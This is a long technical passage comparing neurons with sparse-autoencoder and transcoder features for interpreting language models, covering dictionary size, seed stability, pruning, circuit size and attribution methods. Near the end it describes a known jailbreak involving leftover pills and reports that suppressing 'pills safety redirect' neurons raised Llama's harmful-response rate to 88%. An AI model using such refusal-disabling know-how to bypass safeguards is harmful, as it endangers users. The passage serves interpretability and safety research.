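The error keeps falling, but by less at each step. To see where the improvement comes from, the researchers moved single features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

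Both cases were common. Small dictionaries are incomplete, since 657 of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest SAE had no close match in the smallest. One of these features responds to the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE's error was 3.29 where this feature was active and 2.70 elsewhere. He et al. found a similar case in Llama, where the wider SAE has a feature for Brexit and the closest feature in the narrower one covers historical movements in general.

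Large dictionaries combine concepts that small ones keep apart. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can use nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has no separate features for blue and square.

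To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the output directions of the 49,152 features in a large SAE. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features and explained 55% of the variance. The large SAE's feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time.

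Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, but dictionaries of different sizes are now standard. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes residual-stream SAEs with 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million features for Google's Gemma 3 models, each at several levels of sparsity. Each model has a fixed set of neurons, but its set of features depends on which dictionary a researcher picks.

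### Features that never activate

A dictionary's stated size can also be misleading, because some features never activate. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined six Gemma 3 transcoders and found that between 19% and 37% of the features were never active on a sample of web text. For two Llama-3.1-8B transcoders, the share was under 3%.

The number of active features depends heavily on the training method. With one method, a transcoder with 524,000 features had 263,000 active ones, and doubling its size added none. With another, 895,000 of a million features were active. These counts come from about 200,000 tokens. A feature that responds to one token in a million has an 82% chance of not appearing in a sample that small, so some of the features counted as inactive may just be rare.

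Dead features need no description, so they mostly waste computation. Neurons are rarely dead. Even when Ye and colleagues kept only the ten strongest neurons on each token, more than 98% of the neurons in the Gemma and Llama layers were active at least once.

### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared only if matching by input direction and matching by output direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

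When SAEs were trained with different random seeds, 42% of the features were shared for SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M, and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap was smaller for wider dictionaries, larger with longer training, and larger for the older ReLU design than for top-k.

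At least some of the features without a partner are meaningful. One of them responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The other SAE had no similar feature, and a researcher who trained only that SAE would have had no reason to suspect that one was missing.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a more reassuring explanation. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the dictionary was smaller and the matching rule was looser, comparing only output directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

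Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are rarely active. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable ones, because unstable features tend to respond to word fragments, punctuation and capital letters.

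Each run's unstable features, taken together, also cover much the same region of the activation space as those of other runs. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. One SAE might cover a plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each set can rebuild every point in the plane without negative activations. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, so by the usual rule the SAEs share no features. If this is the main cause, the seed changes how an SAE divides up a region but not which region it covers.

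Gerasimov and colleagues also built an SAE from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, so a dictionary can be made more stable without losing much accuracy. Transcoder features also vary with the random seed, and many of those that do recur match a single neuron.

These results matter more for descriptions than for reconstructions. Two SAEs may predict the model's behaviour equally well and still list different features, so whether a feature appears on a list depends partly on chance in training. A feature's absence is even weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept.

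### What the strongest neurons miss

The full list of neurons avoids all these problems, but the ten strongest neurons on each token explain only 16% of the variance in Gemma's middle layer and 24% in Llama's, far less than the SAEs do. The comparison favors the Gemma SAE, which had about ten times as many active units, but a short list of neurons still leaves out most of the output.

A short list of neurons leaves out the part of the output that is spread thinly over thousands of others. Suppose that ten neurons have an activation of 5, another 9,000 have an activation of 0.2, and their output vectors all have length 1 and unrelated directions. The squared length of the strong neurons' total is about 10 × 25 = 250, and that of the weak neurons' total is about 9,000 × 0.04 = 360. Together, the weak neurons contribute more than half of the output's squared length.

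Unlike a dictionary's error, what a short list of neurons leaves out comes from neurons that a researcher can identify. The researcher can look up their descriptions, though these are a poor guide at such low activations.

A short list of neurons also misses rare, specific concepts. In the earlier search for units that respond to two-word phrases, the Gemma transcoder did much better than the neurons, but partly because of how it was trained. On Qwen 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units whose top exemplar contained a given phrase. They found one for 21.7% of phrases with a Matryoshka transcoder, 2.6% with an ordinary top-k transcoder and 0.6% with neurons. An ordinary transcoder can miss nearly as many phrases as the neurons do.

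### Running the model on pruned neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski's October 2026 test asked whether a few neurons per token are enough to run the model. In Gemma 3 4B, they kept only the strongest neurons in each MLP layer and compared the result with transcoders in two ways. One was the FVU of each layer's output. The other was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities q are from the original's p:

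KL = the sum over all tokens of p × ln(p/q)

If the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the new model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the KL divergence is about 0.085. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

The neurons kept after pruning did badly on their own, with a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that the cause is the normalisation Gemma 3 applies to each MLP's output, and simple geometry makes this plausible. Suppose the kept neurons supply 16% of the output's squared length, at right angles to the rest. Their sum then has a cosine of 0.4 with the true output. If normalisation scales this sum up to the output's full length, the squared error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.2 times the output's squared length. Without the scaling it would be 0.84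 times.

They then trained a linear correction for each layer:

ŷ = Wy + b

Here y is the sum of the kept neurons' contributions, and W is a matrix initialized to the identity. Because y = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, the corrected output is b + a₁(Wd₁) + a₂(Wd₂) + …. Each neuron keeps its activations and gets one new output direction, so descriptions of when it is active still apply, but descriptions of its effect need checking against the new direction.

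With this correction, the pruned neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, and the same was true in other models. The neurons' FVU was still substantially higher. Adding a direct linear path from the layer's input, and then an extra output vector for each neuron, reduced the FVU but not the KL divergence.

The two measures can give conflicting results because later layers don't use every part of a layer's output equally. Suppose an output has one component of size 10 that later layers ignore and another of size 1 that determines the next token. Keeping only the large component gives an FVU of about 0.01 but ruins the prediction, while keeping only the small one gives an FVU of about 0.99 and leaves it unchanged. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

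That conclusion is plausible, but the test favoured the neurons. Their correction was trained to reduce both the KL divergence and the reconstruction error, whereas a transcoder is normally trained on reconstruction error alone. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their dictionaries on both, but not every transcoder in the comparison was trained that way.

Attribution graphs, which trace how a prompt leads to the model's answer, give a different ranking. On 30 prompts, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than equally short lists of neurons, but top-k transcoders did not. Even the transcoders left a lot unexplained. Across nine public sets, their median score ranged from 0.66 for two small models to 0.40 for Qwen 3 14B, and fell from 0.62 to 0.49 between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models.

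### Choosing a measure

KL divergence is the right measure for someone who wants to run a simplified model in place of the original, and neurons with a linear correction currently lead on it. The replacement score matters more for someone tracing why the model gave a particular answer, because the trace can't continue past an error node. The best transcoders lead on that score. Predicting the effect of an intervention requires an approximation that responds to small changes in the input as the layer does. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, pruned neurons matched the MLP's response better than transcoders did, by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity.

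Reconstruction matters most for an inventory of what a layer represents, including things that don't affect the current prediction. An auditor looking for a hidden goal can't assume that the goal changes the model's next-word predictions on ordinary web text, so a low average KL divergence is weak evidence that the dictionary has captured it. A low FVU isn't enough either, since a dictionary can rebuild a vector from features that the model doesn't use.

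A fairer replacement test would give transcoders the same linear correction and the same training on KL divergence as the neurons, with equal numbers of active units. If the transcoders then matched the neurons on KL divergence while keeping their lower FVU, the neurons' lead would have come from the extra training. If the neurons stayed ahead, researchers could test the stronger claim that a short list of neurons leaves out mostly what the model can do without. They would delete from the original model the part of each layer's output that transcoders capture and pruned neurons miss. The claim would hold if the model's behaviour changed little on chat, code and rare safety-relevant prompts as well as web text.

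## Whether neurons or dictionary features give the smaller circuit

To explain why a model continued "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has", a researcher needs only the units that affected that choice. If the units are well chosen, the researcher should have only a few descriptions to read instead of thousands. Circuit size, the number of units needed, therefore tests the choice of units without any explainer or simulator. Until 2026, the published results on this test favoured dictionary features by a wide margin.

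### Faithfulness and completeness

To check that a circuit accounts for a behaviour, researchers run the model with every unit outside the circuit frozen at its average activation. Let m be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the model's score for "have" minus its score for "has". Two ratios then describe a circuit C in a model M:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M without C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

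Here m(M) is the value in the full model, m(C) is the value when only the circuit runs normally, m(M without C) is the value when everything except the circuit runs normally, and m(∅) is the value when all the units are frozen. If these are 4.5, 4.1, 0.9 and 0.5, faithfulness is (4.1 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5) = 0.9 and completeness is (0.9 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

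Both ratios are necessary because models often have redundant parts. If two neurons each track whether the subject is plural, and either is enough by itself, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, because the other neuron still tracks the plural when the circuit is frozen.

Freezing units at their averages preserves whatever the test prompts have in common. If every prompt has the same form, the averages already carry the information that a verb comes next, and the circuit only has to supply what differs between prompts.

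### The 2024 result in favour of features

The main evidence for features came from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open model, with four types of sentence:

| Type | Prompt | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
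| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Fewer than 100 SAE features and error nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Freezing a few nodes of the feature circuit destroyed the behaviour, but doing the same with neurons took hundreds. Crowdworkers also rated the features as significantly more interpretable than the neurons.

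In a footnote, Marks and colleagues define a neuron as any single coordinate of the model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinear function acts on it. Their SAEs read the residual stream and the outputs of attention and MLP layers, so the neurons in this comparison were coordinates of those vectors, not the hidden units of an MLP layer. Such coordinates are largely arbitrary, as Elhage and colleagues argue for word embeddings, so there is no reason to expect a circuit made of them to be small.

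The error nodes also biased the comparison in favor of features. Each one is a whole vector containing everything the dictionary missed at one place in the model and one token, yet it counts as a single node. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair. When they removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the circuits' performance collapsed. The circuit they annotated by hand was also much less faithful, because they raised the threshold for including a node to keep it readable. That left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

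### Reading the neurons before the projection

Arora and colleagues, from Transluce and Stanford, repeated the agreement test on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They found circuits using 300 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the noun was singular or plural, and tested them on 40 new pairs. They ranked every unit by its estimated effect on the verb, kept the top k, and varied k to see how many units a faithful circuit needs.

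The first change was to read the neurons inside the MLP, before the projection back to the residual stream. At the same faithfulness, the circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of the MLP's output coordinates. This is because an active neuron's output vector d is nonzero in nearly all of the 4,096 coordinates of Llama's residual stream, so a circuit of output coordinates needs thousands of nodes to record what one neuron did. Consistent with this, hidden neurons had more extreme effect scores than output coordinates, so a few of them could make up most of the total. The highest-scoring hidden neurons were also spread through the whole model, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

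SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons at this stage, but the remaining gap closed when the researchers changed how they scored units.

### How RelP gives each neuron its share

Replacing a neuron's activation with its value on the paired prompt and running the model again gives the neuron's exact effect on m. Llama-3.1-8B has about 2.75 million combinations of neuron and token on a six-token prompt, so measuring them all this way would take about 2.75 million runs. Gradients give an estimate with less computation. The gradient of m with respect to an activation is the rate at which m changes when the activation changes slightly, and one backward pass computes it for every neuron.

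Gradient-based estimates of each input's contribution can be badly wrong where the model is nonlinear, as in normalisation. Before each block, the model divides the residual-stream vector by a measure of its size. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying each input by the gradient of the first output with respect to it should give that input's share of the 0.6, but it gives 0.384 for the first input and −0.384 for the second. These sum to zero because scaling both inputs together would leave the output unchanged.

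Marks and colleagues had used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over ten steps between the two activations and takes about ten times as much computation. RelP (relevance patching) needs only one backward pass. It has four steps:

1. Record every neuron's activation on the original prompt and on its pair.
2. On the original prompt, treat three things as constants: the divisors in normalisation, the attention weights, and the factor by which SiLU scales its input.
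3. Compute the gradient of m in this simplified model, halving it wherever the two halves of a gated neuron multiply each other.
4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its two activations.

With the divisor held at 5, the first input in the example correctly gets 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 and the second gets nothing. The reason for halving is clear from the earlier gated neuron, which has w₁·z = 4, w₂·z = 3 and an activation of 11.8. SiLU multiplies the 4 by 0.98. If the 0.98 is treated as constant, the activation is 0.98 × 4 × 3, and multiplying the 4 and the 3 by their gradients gives 11.8 each, for a total of twice the activation. Halving gives 5.9 each, which adds up to the activation. Without halving, a path through ten gated layers would get 1,024 times its proper credit.

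Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, developed the same method at the same time. On the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, its estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the exact effects, compared with 0.006 for plain gradients. But when they repeated Marks's test on Pythia-70M with RelP, they still needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the behaviour and about 100 features to explain most of it. They had followed Marks's set-up, so better scoring seems to do little for neurons unless researchers also read them at the right place in the model.

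RelP does not always outperform plain gradients. Arora and colleagues found that RelP and the best plain-gradient method had the same average error on Llama, 0.08, on a public benchmark whose units are whole attention heads and MLP layers.

### About 200 neurons

With both changes, a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the new prompts. Arora and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs". They count a neuron separately at each token, so the number of different neurons is smaller. The SAE circuits could again include error nodes, which should have helped them. The neurons also did well when the researchers found circuits without paired prompts, and when they set the frozen units to zero instead of their averages. Setting them to zero matters because neurons that are active on every prompt can be left out of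 the circuit if they are frozen at their averages.

The main comparison used SAEs of one width, with eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. In an appendix, Arora and colleagues also tested SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 features on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and the width made little difference to the size of the circuits. They tested the 9-billion-parameter model with 16,000 features, and there they more cautiously describe the neurons as competitive with SAE features and approaching their performance. They didn't test dictionaries with hundreds of thousands of features per layer on either model, and the benchmark didn't include transcoders, the usual choice for tracing circuits.

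The circuit may also be small because the task is simple. All the prompts follow four templates, and the circuit only has to carry whether the subject is singular or plural from the subject to the verb. Two hundred units is a lot for one binary fact. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reduced a comparable circuit in a Pythia model with about a billion parameters to 18 MLP neurons, working alongside attention heads. RelP and integrated gradients both ranked all 18 among their top 35. Agreement was weaker further down the rankings, where two ways of scoring the neurons shared 42 of their top 50 but only 356 of their top 1,024. The choice of method therefore has little effect on a short list of the strongest neurons but matters much more for a long list.

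A circuit also includes links. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 links to reach a faithfulness above 0.8, too many for a person to read in a diagram.

Automatic descriptions don't always help with neurons either. In a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 4,140 of layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages, which is what the task requires. The researchers learned this by reading the neuron's exemplars, whereas Transluce's automatic description of its positive activations begins with words for qualities or categories.

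### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Anthropic's researchers first traced these steps with cross-layer transcoders. Arora and colleagues traced them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with neurons, keeping those that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens.

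This left 257 neurons. The researchers sorted the 23 they had picked by hand into six groups, which matched the categories Anthropic had found: Dallas (2 neurons), Texas (2), "state" (6), "capital" (6), "say a capital" (4) and "say Austin" (3). Some of the matches are loose. One of the Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons has a description that refers to words ending in "un".

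They then multiplied the activations of each group by a number between −4 and 4. Doing this to any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, usually in the way the group's name suggests. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, Llama named the capital of a different state.

Neuron 8,079 in layer 23 is described as activating negatively on the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about state capitals. On most of them, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". A single neuron with a sensible description therefore controls the second step of the reasoning, from state to capital, on most of these questions, which critics of neurons would not have predicted.

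The account of the whole circuit is weaker because it leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. People chose the other 23 with Anthropic's categories already in mind, which partly explains why the result resembles Anthropic's circuit. The researchers had also removed 12 neurons before counting, reasoning that these appeared in every circuit at many tokens and carried no information specific to the task. Seven of the 12 appear in a separate experiment on how Llama guesses a user's gender, where they have some of the highest scores but no descriptions. A complete account of the model would have to include what these neurons do.

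Arora and colleagues say themselves that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Grouping the neurons automatically

ADAG, their follow-up from April 2026, replaces the hand sorting. A neuron's causes and effects are often at other tokens. For example, Arora and colleagues found that more than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributes most to a prediction is at an earlier token than the one being predicted from. ADAG therefore gives each neuron two profiles. The input profile records how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output profile records how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely next tokens.

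Two neurons belong together if both profiles are alike. Let a be the cosine similarity of their input profiles and b that of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. Their overall similarity on a prompt is

s = 2ab / (a + b)

or zero if a and b are both zero. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, s is 0.45. If the two neurons respond to the same tokens but push the answer in opposite directions, so that b is negative, s is 0, whereas an ordinary average of 0.9 and −0.2 would still be 0.35. ADAG averages s over all the prompts on which both neurons appear, then uses a clustering algorithm to divide the neurons into groups with high similarity inside each group. The researchers choose the number of groups, which was 64 for the questions about capitals.

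Language models then describe each group's inputs and outputs. On the hand-made Dallas groups, their descriptions had been about as good as a person's, or better.

The automatic groups reproduced the main findings. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero cut this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Setting the group for the first word of a capital city to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Removing most of the other groups one at a time had almost no effect, and several have labels about places unrelated to the question, such as Hawaii or Las Vegas.

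The labels are also less settled than the groups. The appendix gives many groups two short labels, which don't always agree. Group 0 is labeled "western state capitals" in one place and "Montana capitals" in another.

ADAG's second, more realistic test uses a known jailbreak in which a user complains about "ridiculous" advice, says that five pills are left over and asks the model to hurry. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of its responses to this prompt. Arora and colleagues traced 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. Setting the activations of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised the rate to 88%. Doubling the activations of a group of 23 that responds to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Damage to the model may explain some of the increase, because 21% of the responses were incoherent in the first case and 13% in the second, compared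 with 5% normally. Still, the 13 neurons seem to be part of what makes Llama refuse, and an auditor could find them without a dictionary. Setting a third group, labelled "urgent medication reminders", to zero prevented all harmful responses, but the researchers think this group just helps the model follow instructions, which a reader couldn't have guessed from its label.

### A comparison on harder behaviours

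Arora and colleagues traced neurons on several harder tasks, but they compared the number of neurons with the number of SAE features only on subject-verb agreement. On 10,000 addition problems, they found neurons for each possible last digit of the sum that contribute to the answer almost only when the sum ends in that digit. This supports neurons as units, but the neurons' descriptions can miss this role. The neuron for sums ending in 7 is described in terms of years in discussions of US presidents and historical timelines. On antonyms in nine languages, they found neurons for "hot" and for temperature but no single neuron for the idea of an opposite. They had already found a neuron for capitals, though, that matters on nearly every prompt. These results don't show whether a dictionary would need fewer units for the same behaviours.

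The sizes of published circuits don't show whether neurons or features give the smaller circuit, because each size depends on the threshold the researchers set. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), which uses a language model to group and name the features in a circuit, a graph for a question about capitals has 40 to 80 features after heavy pruning and about 585 at a looser setting. The Dallas circuit, with 257 neurons, falls between these sizes.

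A decisive test would instead compare circuit sizes at a fixed faithfulness threshold. It could use Llama-3.1-8B, which has described neurons, public SAEs and public transcoders, and cover the behaviours already traced with neurons: two-step questions, addition and the jailbreak. For each kind of unit, researchers would rank the candidates with RelP and report the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8 and a completeness below 0.2 on new prompts with different wording. They would try several dictionary widths and run the dictionary circuits both with the error nodes available and with them frozen, since a circuit that needs error nodes contains parts that nobody can describe. The neuron circuit sizes would have to include the always-active neurons.

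A circuit of 300 neurons with accurate descriptions could still be more useful than one of 100 features with vague descriptions. The researchers could test this by giving a person, or a language model, only the descriptions and links in each circuit and asking for a prediction of the original model's answer when a given group of neurons or features is suppressed. The results would support using neurons if their circuits were no more than a few times larger and led to equally good predictions. If readers could predict the effects only after going back to the exemplars, as the researchers did with the plural-noun neuron, the neurons would be good units with inadequate descriptions.

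## How many transcoder features are single neurons

When Shabalin and Piotrowski built a neuron circuit and a transcoder circuit for the same prompt, they noticed that many transcoder features had a counterpart among the neurons of the same layer, with similar exemplars, links and effects on the next token. They then examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models to see how common this is. To the extent that features copy neurons, describing a model's features also describes its neurons.

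### The cosine test

A transcoder feature has an input direction and an output direction, and so does each half of a sign-split neuron. The positive half has the input direction w₁ + w₂ and the output direction d. The negative half has w₁ − w₂ and −d. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if, for the same half of the same neuron,

cos(feature's input direction, neuron's input direction) > t

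cos(feature's output direction, neuron's output direction) > t

where t is 0.6 in some of their analyses and 0.7 in others. A feature with cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 fails, because it responds to the same inputs as the neuron but does something else with them.

Random directions are unlikely to reach either threshold. Gemma 3 4B's vectors have 2,560 numbers, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and the best match among 20,480 random directions would be around 0.09. A feature with a cosine of 0.7 is still not a copy of the neuron, since only about half of its squared length lies along the neuron's direction. The researchers set the threshold by plotting the two cosines for every feature. In most transcoders, a separate cluster of features had high values on both, and the edge of that cluster was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the transcoder.

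Features that match a neuron in both input and output directions also activate like that neuron. For a sample of features whose output directions closely matched a neuron's, the researchers used AUC to measure how well the neuron's activation predicts whether the feature is active. AUC is the chance that the neuron's activation is higher on a token where the feature is active than on one where it isn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The median AUC was about 0.98 or higher for features with an input cosine above 0.7, but only about 0.6 for those with an input cosine between 0.3 and 0.5.

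A neuron is among the strongest 32 in its layer about three times as often as its neuron feature is active. The feature therefore mainly covers the neuron's strong activations, where neurons do as well as transcoder features on the sorting test. A description written from a neuron's top exemplars should fit its neuron feature well.

### A small part of the dictionary, about half of the activations

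The table shows four transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection, each with about 262,000 features per layer. The threshold for counting a feature as a neuron feature is 0.7. The "earlier" and "later" columns show averages over the first and second halves of each model.

| Model | Sign-split neurons, relative to dictionary size | Neuron features in the dictionary, later layers | Share of activations, earlier layers | Share of activations, later layers |
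|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.3% | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.8% | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.7% | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.4% | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |

Neuron features can be a small part of the dictionary and still account for half of its activations because they are active far more often than other features. In Gemma 3 4B, they would have to be active about 15 times as often.

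The share of the dictionary rises with model size, which Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute to larger models having more neurons while the dictionary stays the same size. The first column fits that explanation, since the share stays close to what one feature per sign-split neuron would give. The share of activations has no steady trend in this table, but it rises steadily, from 58% to 83%, at the looser threshold of 0.6 in a single layer two-thirds of the way through each model. The looser count includes duplicates, though, since in the 27B model 97,000 features count as neuron features in a layer with 43,008 sign-split neurons.

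Across all 13 transcoders, neuron features accounted for 14% to 59% of activations in the later layers, and for more than half in seven of the transcoders. In the earlier layers, they accounted for 10% to 46%. The trend across layers is less regular in Qwen models than in Gemma models, and in Qwen 3 1.7B the share falls with depth. In circuits, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one transcoder, and at most 33% in the first third. The researchers suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make transcoders less likely to copy them. If so, the choice between neurons and features matters most for the early layers.

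Shabalin and Piotrowski also studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers, which Feucht and colleagues had already traced mainly to 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting those neurons to zero cuts accuracy from about 94% to 24%. A public transcoder for that layer has 87 features that write to the same part of the output, and 63 of them closely match the output direction of one of the 28 neurons. Removing all 87 features cut accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 cut it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. The 24 seem to carry part of the computation, at least when the 63 are gone, because removing them as well lowered accuracy by another 45 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with Shabalin and Piotrowski's view that the 24 are artefacts of incomplete training.

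### Do the other features recur in a second run?

A feature that matches no neuron could be a concept that the layer spreads over several neurons, which is what dictionaries are supposed to find, or a direction that training happened to settle on. To tell these apart, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of top-k transcoders, differing only in random seed, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder in the pair had a feature with a cosine similarity to it above 0.7 on both the input and the output side.

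| Features in the dictionary | Stable | Neuron features | Both | Share of activations from stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

At every dictionary size, about nine in ten neuron features are stable, but features that match no neuron rarely are. In the largest dictionary, roughly one in a hundred of these has a counterpart in the other run, and 86% of all activations come from features that the second run did not reproduce.

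A million-feature dictionary yields only 22,000 stable features, about as many as the layer's 20,480 sign-split neurons. Only 10,500 of these stable features are neuron features. The other 11,500 match no neuron, up from 2,200 in the smallest dictionary. A wider transcoder therefore finds more recurring structure, but the amount grows very slowly with width.

The result also depends on the type of transcoder. With JumpReLU, the design that Gemma Scope uses, a dictionary of 262,000 features had 67,000 stable features and only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 features therefore recurred without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these features, so their broader claim that only neuron features recur is too strong. Paulo and Belrose had also found that stability depends on the design, with top-k SAEs less stable across seeds than an older type.

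A feature can also fail this test and still reflect something real, because two runs can divide the same region of the activation space differently. Gerasimov and colleagues saw this in a synthetic model whose true features they knew. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not check for such regions.

### Does the transcoder respond to changes as the layer does?

Their next test compares how the two respond to small changes in the input. A layer's Jacobian is a table of these responses for a given token. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. A transcoder has a Jacobian too, and each active feature contributes its output direction multiplied by its input direction.

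Olah explains that comparing Jacobians is a reasonable test of mechanism because two sets of weights can compute exactly the same thing, for example if two neurons swap places, or if a ReLU neuron's input weights double while its output weights halve. Comparing the weights would show a difference where there is none, but the Jacobian is the same in both cases. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, measure the agreement between Jacobians by writing each as one long list of numbers and taking the cosine between the lists.

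For Gemma Scope transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, the cosine with the layer's Jacobian was about 0.3. It was also about 0.3 with only the neuron features, and about 0.05 with only the other features.

A small example suggests that the test doesn't penalise a feature simply for combining neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, each of which passes one input straight to one output. Its Jacobian has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). A feature that copies the first neuron contributes the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). A feature for a concept spread evenly over both neurons contributes (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). Each has a cosine of 0.71 with the layer's Jacobian. A feature that captures a real combination of neurons should therefore add to the agreement, as Shabalin and Piotrowski argue.

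There are still reasons not to expect a cosine near 1. A transcoder with 47 active features can respond to a change only along their 47 output directions, a limit that the skip connection was meant to ease. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the agreement got worse as transcoders grew. Olah adds that superposition should blur a layer's Jacobian. If a concept is spread over ten neurons, he expects one large component for the concept and nine small ones for the other things those neurons help to represent, and a good transcoder would ignore the nine. These points can explain why the total is only 0.3, but they explain less well why the features that match no neuron, which are most of the dictionary, add almost nothing.

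### How far do the features move in training?

Each feature's input direction is random at the start of training, so the cosine between its directions before and after training measures how much of the random start remains. In a top-k transcoder with 262,000 features, the median cosine was close to 0 for neuron features and 0.48 for the others, many of which were above 0.8. What remains of the random start helps to explain why a different seed gives different features.

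In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most features that were ever active had turned a long way, whether or not they matched a neuron. So the small movement comes at least partly from the top-k training method, as the low stability did.

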